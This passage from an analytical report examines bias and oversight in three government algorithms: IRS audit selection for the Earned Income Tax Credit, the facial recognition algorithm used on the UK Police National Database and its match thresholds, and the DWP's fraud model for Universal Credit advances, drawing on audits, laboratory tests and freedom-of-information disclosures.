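The gap was 1.96 percentage points under the IRS's actual selection and would have been 1.08 if the agency had known exactly who overclaimed credits. Missing data may explain some of the excess. Birth records more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns, which makes it harder to confirm that a father may claim his child.

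The same number of audits would find about 70 per cent more underreporting under the new target. They would also cost much more, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns, and such returns would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of the EITC returns audited. On these figures, the average audit would cost roughly $310 more and find about $4,200 more. The Treasury would not collect all of that money, because taxpayers can appeal and some cannot pay. With a fixed number of trained examiners, the IRS would also have to audit fewer EITC claimants.

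### Why nobody had measured the gap

People outside the government could not have made these calculations, because tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods secret. But they could see hints. A 2019 study of audits by county found that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black. In 2021 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, found that EITC audits were disproportionately common in five southern states.

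The IRS itself had the returns, the names and addresses, and the random audits. Like DUO, it measured success in a way that did not reveal the problem. Its main measure was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue, and it took a low rate as a sign that the program was finding real errors. But according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS also counted an audit as a success when the taxpayer did not reply, and IRS officials told the GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A program that selected people who don't answer letters would therefore have looked accurate.

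The IRS regularly reviewed the Dependent Database but did not fully examine whether its data and assumptions could cause bias. The GAO found, without needing to estimate race, that some of the risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. This led Treasury economists to begin working with a team at Stanford University (Stanford HAI, 2023). The IRS showed members of the team how it selected returns, on condition that they did not publish details that would help people avoid an audit. The Treasury also checked the results for confidential information before publication.

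Secrecy was an obstacle in this case because outsiders could not have measured the racial gap without the government's help. But the researchers needed access to the data, which the IRS could grant without making the program public. The agency had the information all along, but its staff had not used it to look for a racial gap.

### Changes at the IRS since 2023

In his May 2023 letter, Werfel accepted that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. Wyden partly blamed years of budget cuts, which he said had driven out trained staff and left the agency too dependent on flawed algorithms. In September the IRS (2023) told Wyden that its own research had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of EITC claimants, said it had changed how the risk scores used information about where children live, and announced two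 pilots whose results it would report publicly.

New EITC audits in the responsible division fell by 53 per cent in one year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). This drop would narrow the overall racial gap in audit rates even if the selection method stayed the same, but it would not by itself change how much more often the IRS audits Black EITC claimants than other EITC claimants.

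The IRS partly changed how it selects returns for audit. In 2024, a new scoring model within the Dependent Database largely replaced the old one. One pilot tests a machine-learning model that could replace the database's rules, and a second looks for false business expenses on EITC returns, an idea that follows from the Stanford research. The IRS also recovered many missing parental records, but fathers' details remained incomplete, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers.

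In May 2025 the IRS still had no results to show whether the racial gap had narrowed, and TIGTA criticised the agency for setting no goals for reducing the gap. The IRS said it would compare future results with the gaps found in the earlier studies, and agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. All six recommendations the GAO made in 2024 were still open in January 2025.

The IRS then lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). FedScoop reported that one official told the GAO the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because it might have nobody left to do the audits. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) found that audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers.

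The IRS is using more AI. It listed 126 uses in June 2025 and could withhold 65 of them from the public federal inventory, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2026 it was testing an AI agent that helps staff with routine work after another system has flagged a possible fraud, according to Bracken's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026).

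The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed five of the IRS's high-impact AI uses and found no testing documents for four of them (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS staff said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The IRS promised to finish impact assessments, which set out a system's risks and safeguards, by November 2026.

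A study like the Stanford one would be harder to arrange now. President Trump revoked Biden's equity order in January 2025, and the IRS research unit that estimates taxpayers' race has since lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

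## Facial recognition in the UK police database

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face in the Police National Database, where forces across the UK share intelligence. An inquiry that followed the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended such a system, and the database opened in 2011. Face searches became possible in 2013, and police now run about 25,000 a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

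The ministry bought the search algorithm from Cognitec. Because it was a finished product, the police could mainly change its settings, whereas Amsterdam could reweight the training data when its own model turned out to be biased. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the algorithm produced more false matches for women, Black people and younger people. They raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later.

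### From a camera image to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person, often from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The algorithm compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. (Parliament's research office, POST, gives a figure of over 16.5 million.) Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software discards every photograph that scores below a set threshold and lists the others as candidates, highest score first. A score of 0.80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the two faces belong to the same person, and scores from different companies' algorithms are not comparable.

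A trained operator then looks at the candidates. If the operator thinks one of them is the suspect, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence.

Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that large numbers of people in the database were never charged with a crime. Suppose one of them is a Ms Clarke, whom police detained in 2016 and released. Years later, a camera films a woman stealing from a chemist's in a town Ms Clarke has never visited, and Ms Clarke's photograph scores 0.77 against the image. An operator looking for the thief will see her photograph if the threshold is 0.75, but not if it is 0.80.

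But the thief may be in the database too. If the camera filmed her from above and the picture is blurred, her own photograph might score only 0.76. The higher threshold would then protect Ms Clarke but also miss the thief.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, shows how this trade-off affects the results of many searches. The table applies the laboratory's rates to 1,000 hypothetical searches, in which 400 of the suspects are in the database and 600 are not.

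| Threshold | Suspect found (of 400) | Suspect missed | Only wrong people returned (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 368 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 390 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 396 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 398 | 2 | 79 |
| 0.70 | 399 | 1 | 196 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 prevents 180 false matches and loses three correct ones, which seems worthwhile. Raising it further to 0.90 prevents only 16 more false matches and loses another 28 correct ones. The laboratory used clear photographs, and a high threshold would probably lose more correct matches with blurred ones.

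### How the laboratory tested the algorithm

The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras, with some police cadets under 18. London's Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022 to test another company's algorithm. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory placed photographs of the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white men and women.

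It then ran 3,513 searches in which the database contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer in the probe image, and 3,914 in which it did not. In the second set, any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It put the right person second in two others and could not process the picture in the last. It never confused a pair of identical twins with each other. Judged on these results alone, the algorithm would have looked excellent, with almost no difference between groups.

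The differences appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. The laboratory's false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate, whereas the false positive rates for Amsterdam's welfare model were shares of applicants.

| Person in the probe image | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
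| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.70, more than seven in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. Race alone explains the pattern poorly, because at 0.80 the false match rate for Black men was close to that for white men, and the high rate for Black people as a group came almost entirely from women.

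At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed some groups more often than others. It found 83.0 per cent of the Black men who were in the database and 90.5 per cent of the white men. This difference was not statistically distinguishable from the overall pattern by race, in which the algorithm found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. At 0.85, the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant, and the algorithm still found more than 97 per cent of the people who were in the database.

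### "One hundred times"

News reports and politicians have said that the algorithm is 100 times worse for one group than for another, but they have not all compared the same groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) compared Black women with white women and found false positives almost 100 times more frequent "at certain settings". At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate is 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for white women. The ratio is about 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70.

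Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), used the figure of 100 for the ratio of the false positive rate for Asian faces to that for white faces. This ratio also holds only at a match threshold of 0.80, where the rates for men and women combined were 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white faces. The ratio is about 8 at a threshold of 0.75 and about 4 at 0.70.

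The ratio shrinks at lower thresholds because false positives become common for everybody, but the difference between the rates grows. Between Black and white women, it is about 10 percentage points at a threshold of 0.80 and 57 points at 0.70. The ratio of 100 is also uncertain, because the rate of 0.04 per cent for white people has an equally large standard error, as a single false match in the whole group would produce. A second false match would have roughly halved the ratio.

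Other reports are less accurate. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* mentions higher error rates for older people, but the laboratory found that they had a lower false positive rate. At 0.80, the rate was 0.1 per cent for people aged 42 and over and 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, includes a ratio of 358, but this concerns a different system and compares West African women over 65 with Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

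### How far the test applies to real searches

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so although their measured false positive rate was 9.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a stranger with a similar face. False positives should be more common in real searches at the same threshold.

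The racial gap could be smaller in practice. The test database held equal numbers of each group, while the real one presumably reflects who police arrest. In the arrest figures used by the National Physical Laboratory, white men accounted for 69 per cent of arrests across the six groups in the table and Black women for 1 per cent. If custody photographs followed the same pattern, the software would compare a white male suspect with about 13 million photographs of white men, and a Black female suspect with about 190,000 of Black women. The laboratory notes that a database's make-up can affect the differences between groups, but it did not test the real police database.

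A false match directly affects people like Ms Clarke, whom the software offers as a possible suspect, rather than the person in the probe image, who may never learn of the search. Most false candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the groups that police search for most often also supply more of the false candidates. The laboratory found that how often police search for each group could matter more than the algorithm's own bias. With equal numbers of probe images from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates. When the laboratory weighted the probe images to match arrests, their share fell to 9 per cent.

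That is still nine times Black women's share of the arrests. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests but 27 per cent of the false candidates, while white men made up 69 per cent of the arrests but 29 per cent of the false candidates.

None of this explains why the algorithm has more trouble with some groups, because the laboratory measured only its output. Biometric Update reported that the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec had replaced its face-finding technology between those versions. Cognitec says its upgrades have "significantly minimized bias". If so, part of the bias lasted because the Home Office did not update the software. An earlier test of the algorithm used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police found no variation between groups in database searches, according to *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.

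### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

In 2017 Paul Wiles, then the biometrics commissioner, warned that the uneven quality of custody photographs risked "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021 and tested it the following year. Wilding and Boffey report that the tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

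The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test in the winter of 2023, while also working to increase the number of searches. Police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024. Their coordinating body, the National Police Chiefs' Council, ordered a higher threshold, which according to its own documents "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex.

The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

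The fall to 14 per cent overstates the loss to detectives, because the figure covers possible matches, many of which would have been the wrong people. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 missed only 8 per cent of the suspects who were in the database. If police images were as clear as the laboratory's, nearly all of the lost matches would have been false. Real camera images are often worse, so the higher threshold must also have removed some correct matches. Judging the decision would require knowing how many of the lost candidates operators had previously confirmed as the suspect, but the passages that Wilding and Boffey quote from the council's documents don't include that number.

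The algorithm's bias came with the software. Unlike Rotterdam's officials, who could not remove the bias from their model, the police chiefs had a setting that greatly reduced it, but they gave that setting up because it produced too few leads. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told the journalists that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that such an argument would be unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

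The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. However, the Home Office had written that, at the police setting, the algorithm returns the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the large racial differences appear. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include searches for people whom the police have never photographed in custody, and such searches are unlikely to be rare.

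### The argument for a lower threshold

The police have a serious case for accepting more false positives. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* describes a search that identified a man within ten minutes and led to his arrest within 24 hours, which helped protect the victim. It also mentions a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. Police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people. These are selected successes and do not show how many searches each one takes, but some of these cases might have gone unsolved under a stricter setting.

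Police also treat a match as intelligence, which can suggest a line of inquiry but is not evidence. In February 2026 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told Parliament that officers must corroborate every match and that the algorithm makes no decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2026). If an operator can quickly see that Ms Clarke is not the thief, her appearance on the list wastes a few minutes of police time, which is much less serious than missing a rapist because his photograph scored 0.79.

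This argument depends on how well people reject false candidates, which the National Physical Laboratory did not test. Rejecting them is harder than it sounds, because the software picks the faces in the database that look most like the suspect's. Ms Clarke, for example, is on the list because she resembles the thief.

Little evidence of harm had emerged when the bias became public. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this to "luck" rather than design. It said police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

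### Who learned of the bias, and when

The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, almost 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

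During that period, in early 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search every suspect's image before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It is unclear whether the inspectors knew about the bias. Anyone who read their advice without the test results could not weigh the extra false matches against the extra arrests.

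Secrecy hindered oversight here because the data regulator could not investigate a problem it had not heard about. But the people who set the threshold had the test results and still chose the more biased setting. Publication brought more scrutiny, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine the searches but kept the algorithm in use.

### Questions from Parliament and inspections in 2026

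In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary whether police were still using the old algorithm, how many wrongful arrests there had been, and how the Home Office kept track of them. By then, the committee had heard allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after facial recognition errors. In one case, which came after the laboratory's report, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away.

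The ICO had meanwhile begun auditing individual forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes an audit of database searches at Leicestershire Police. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* summarises later audit findings, in which the ICO called compliance "inconsistent overall". Forces needed better training and clearer records of where personal information came from and how they used it. They also had to make sure their search images came from appropriate sources. An unsuitable probe image can undermine a search before the algorithm runs, and the threshold alone cannot correct for it because image quality changes the scores of both correct and incorrect candidates.

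According to CaraComp, the police inspectorate reported in November that 74 per cent of the 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted in the same way as the chiefs' council, that rate was well above the 56 per cent that forces had wanted in 2024, so the police had evidently not returned to the stricter setting.

The inspectors found that some officers had "placed excessive reliance on potential matches" without making enough checks. Police rules require corroboration however good the match looks, so this is misuse. It also weakens the main argument for a low threshold, which depends on officers catching the algorithm's mistakes. When officers treat a match as proof, Black women face a higher risk of wrongful suspicion because the algorithm's false positive rate is higher for them. The inspectors also found that forces had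 kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so searches can still include people like Ms Clarke who should not be in them.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested one from Idemia, for a new national face-matching service, using the same volunteers' photographs. When the results came out in December 2025, the Home Office said that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This statement does not commit the police to using those settings. The old algorithm also had no statistically significant differences in false positives at 0.85, but the police had not wanted a stricter setting. The human rights committee therefore asked whether police would have to use the unbiased settings or merely be able to.

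By November 2026 the Home Office was describing the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It had expected the algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but now said forces could introduce it from 2027.

The same announcement proposed an independent watchdog and a law on police facial recognition. Police technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a code of practice would set rules for all forces. If a force refused to comply, the watchdog could go to court to stop it from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

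Parts of the plan suit street cameras better than database searches. For example, it would let police use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people may be in an area, which makes little sense for a search of old custody photographs. Mandatory bias tests would apply to both uses, but the Cognitec algorithm had already been tested for bias, and police chiefs had the results when they lowered the threshold.

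William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but said it lacked detail. He asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, whether the new body would have enough money and expertise, and how national technical and operational standards would emerge. Those standards would presumably have to cover the threshold. Webster expects the details in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote in mid-November.

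## The UK fraud model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who need money sooner can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, and a machine-learning model checked requests for signs of fraud. Like the police chiefs, DWP officials knew about differences between groups before the public did and kept using the system.

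DWP used to see every claimant face to face before paying an advance. After it opened online applications, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP began trialling the model in 2021–22 and has used it routinely since May 2022.

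The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a model that learns from past claims and gives each new request for a benefit advance a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and a caseworker reviews the request. The caseworker isn't shown the score or told that the model made the referral. Caseworkers also receive some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so they cannot assume that every case is suspicious. Mrs Demir's imaginary city lacked these protections against automation bias.

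### How the results became public

DWP's accounts for 2021–22 gave the first public confirmation that it was using machine learning to detect fraud, according to *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* by Public Law Project, a legal charity that later pressed for details. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the department was analysing the model's fairness every week, but DWP told Parliament it had no plans to publish how the model worked (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

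In its 2023–24 annual report, DWP wrote that a fairness analysis had raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but it withheld the results. Public Law Project then obtained an 11-page internal analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant differences related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. A statistical difference is not necessarily unfair, so the annual report may have been accurate, but its readers could not check without the results.

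In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, recommended that DWP share its results. The department briefed the committee privately in June and published a new analysis in July. Outside pressure therefore led the department to disclose the differences its own staff had found.

### Who the model referred

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the caseworker refused the advance. It gives each figure as a ratio to that of a comparison group, the largest group in the category. A referral ratio of 2 means the model referred a group's requests twice as often as the comparison group's.

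The assessment gives these ratios without the underlying percentages, so it doesn't directly show how often the model referred legitimate requests. The missing comparison can be worked out by assuming a value for t, the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. If r is the referral ratio and c the correct-referral ratio, then:

wrong-referral ratio = r × (1 − c × t) / (1 − t)

The last column below compares the groups' false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose. The calculation assumes that t is 20 per cent and counts a referral as wrong whenever a caseworker approved the request.

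| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral | Wrong referral, if t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 58.7 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.29 |
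| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The evidence of a fault is clearest for claimants aged 45 to 65. The model referred them more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were less often correct. (Trendall's article puts the starting age at 35, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group.) The figure of 49 for the oldest claimants is striking, but they made only 0.1 per cent of the requests. People over 66 can usually receive Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit, so the model was trained on few ordinary cases.

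Caseworkers refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, so the two groups' false discovery rates were almost equal. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so they were also more than twice as likely to have a legitimate request held up. This difference barely depends on the assumed 20 per cent, because referrals were about equally accurate for both groups.

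A model can also be equally accurate for two groups while applying a lower threshold to one. Suppose it refers 100 requests from each group, and 20 in each are fraudulent. In the first group, every request had a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent. In the second, 10 requests were almost certainly fraudulent and the other 90 each had about an 11 per cent chance. The average chance is the same in both groups, but the model referred most people in the second on much weaker grounds. DWP would need to compare requests with similar scores to rule this out.

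The department used a weak test, treating a result as "good" when both ratios lay on the same side of 1. Couples passed because both their ratios were below 1. The model referred them slightly less often than single claimants, but their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct, almost as poor a result as for the oldest claimants. The youngest claimants also passed, although at the assumed 20 per cent they were 1.58 times as likely to face a wrong referral.

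These figures describe requests rather than the people named on them. The department points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. A false request may therefore give the age or nationality of someone who does not exist, and a high fraud rate among requests that list a non-UK nationality would not show that real non-UK nationals commit fraud more often. Honest claimants whose requests resemble the false ones still face the extra checks.

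### When the caseworker's decision counts as the truth

A caseworker's refusal is weaker evidence of fraud than DWP suggests when it describes refused requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". A referred claimant has to send additional evidence, and someone who cannot produce it may be refused even if everything on the form is true. The IRS had a similar problem when it counted a taxpayer's failure to reply as a successful audit.

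Suppose caseworkers refuse 20 of every 100 referred requests from each group, UK and non-UK nationals. If all 20 refusals of UK nationals concern fraud, but 8 of the 20 refusals of non-UK nationals concern honest people who lacked the right papers, the model was wrong about 80 UK nationals and 88 non-UK nationals. The published correct-referral ratio would still be 1. Leniency towards one group would have the opposite effect, making the model look less accurate for that group than it was. The low accuracy for older claimants might partly reflect such leniency, though it would have to be considerable to explain a ratio of 0.58.

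Hiding the risk score keeps it from influencing the caseworker, but the caseworker still reviews all the relevant information, which presumably includes the claimant's age and often nationality. DWP also feeds the outcomes of reviews back into the model, which can create the same kind of feedback loop as in Mrs Demir's city. The random low-risk cases help limit this loop, but DWP cannot use them to check whether the caseworkers' decisions were right.

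A better check would be for a second official to re-examine a sample of decisions without seeing nationality or age. DWP could also compare how often claimants from each group overturn a refusal on appeal. Its estimate of harm has the same weakness. Legitimate requests that the model referred had a median delay of one day, but DWP counts a request as legitimate only if a caseworker approved it, so an honest claimant who was wrongly refused is counted as a fraudster whom the model caught.

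### The characteristics DWP could not test

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, but DWP tested only age. Claimants give their date of birth when they apply, but questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion are optional. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant claimants have answered, and too few of those the model rated high risk had done so.

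Such a rule is reasonable because missing answers can leave the true figures very uncertain. If 60 of 100 referred claimants state their ethnicity and 12 say they are Black, the true number could be from 12 to 52. People who expect unfair treatment may be less likely to answer, and a fraudster's answer may be false. These problems would remain even if DWP published the model's code and kept nothing else secret.

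Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". It accused the department of acting as if the missing data excused it from its legal duty to ensure equal treatment. DWP says there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination, because a person makes every decision and the safeguards protect all legitimate claimants, whatever their characteristics.

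Amnesty is right that DWP cannot infer equal treatment from data it does not have, but "untestable" is too strong. Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's students to official records of their origins, and US Treasury economists estimated race from taxpayers' names and addresses. DWP said it could find no direct proxies for the other characteristics, and its assessment did not attempt a similar estimate. These methods would be harder to use where fraudsters had invented the names, but DWP could at least apply them to the requests that caseworkers approved.

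DWP also defined protected characteristics too narrowly. It classed nationality as unprotected because, it said, the Act merely refers to it. But the Act's definition of race includes nationality, so the gap in referrals between UK and non-UK nationals is relevant to race discrimination law. This comparison does not separately measure outcomes for British citizens from ethnic minorities, who are counted as UK nationals. Because the department had only one characteristic that it accepted as protected, it also could not examine combinations such as older women or disabled people from a minority.

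### Seven thousand refusals

The model's direct savings were small. In a letter titled *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's top civil servant, Schofield (2025), said that over three years caseworkers had refused about 7,000 requests the model had identified, saving less than £5 million. The NAO put the saving at £4.4 million, or roughly £630 for each refusal. DWP could not tell the auditors what the model had cost because it did not separate this from its other spending on data analysis.

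Schofield's figures make the model's contribution look modest, although the fairness assessment had said that it "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of advances fraud. The NAO's original estimate works out at £65–98 million a year. By 2021–22, before the model entered routine use, DWP's estimate was already £20–85 million, even though it used a wider definition of fraud. The 2024–25 estimate was £0–60 million. The last two ranges overlap too much to show how far fraud fell after the model went live. Schofield also credited the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

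Caroline Selman, a researcher at Public Law Project, said the small saving "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". DWP had justified the model partly by citing the size of the fraud problem and the model's effectiveness. The 7,000 refusals amount to about 2,300 a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the number of advances paid in 2024–25.

DWP replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk. More precisely, caseworkers' refusal rate was 2.9 times as high for requests the model referred as for requests in a random control sample. That is an improvement on random checks, but it is a poor guide to how much fraud the model catches. If a model this accurate referred 5 per cent of requests, it would find less than 15 per cent of those that caseworkers would refuse.

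The department's strongest argument is that without targeting, it would have to accept more fraud or demand evidence from everyone, which would burden far more honest people. Whether the present balance is reasonable depends on how many legitimate requests the model delays for each request that caseworkers refuse, and neither the fairness assessment nor Schofield's letter gives that number. Schofield wrote that DWP had no formal random programme to measure advances fraud precisely, but the control sample already records caseworkers' decisions on randomly chosen requests and could provide at least a rough estimate.

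### A public record with 17 gaps

In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) added the model to the government's public transparency records, which had been mandatory for such systems since 2024. DWP withheld 17 fields from the entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. DWP believes the details could help people defraud it.

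The missing fields include the model's name and structure, the amount of training data, and how DWP collected and cleaned it. DWP also withholds how often it uses the model and whether the data are complete and representative. Knowing the model's structure might help a fraudster, but knowing the number of training records seems less likely to. Knowing whether the data represent older claimants or non-UK nationals would help outsiders look for the source of the bias.

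Even the fields that DWP did fill in are vague, describing the model's inputs as "features using claim characteristics". According to the NAO, age is the only protected characteristic among them, included because it can affect the size of an advance. The public documents therefore establish that the model over-refers some groups, but not which inputs or past decisions cause this. Selman objected that departments could be "marking their own homework", because the complaints process for freedom-of-information requests does not cover gaps in these records.

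### Retraining and new models in 2026

DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and repeat the fairness analysis. On 3 September 2026, the Public Accounts Committee published a letter from DWP, dated 10 July, about an "effectiveness assessment" of the model (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). Retraining would have to reduce unnecessary referrals of older claimants and non-UK nationals, because referring more people from the other groups without good reason would improve the ratios without helping anyone.

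The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited DWP and saw confidential information. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. DUO's check in 2019 had also found no protected characteristic among the inputs. The IMA closed its inquiry in August, satisfied that the EU citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. Its published reasons do not explain how this fits with the finding that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The IMA may have seen separate figures for EU citizens, but the public cannot check them.

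The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), published in July, found that overpayments had fallen in a year from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit spending. Most of the fall came from less fraud over earnings, such as undeclared self-employment income, so the drop is not evidence that the advances model works.

In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The government gave none of these figures in its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It said DWP did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally correct, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review.

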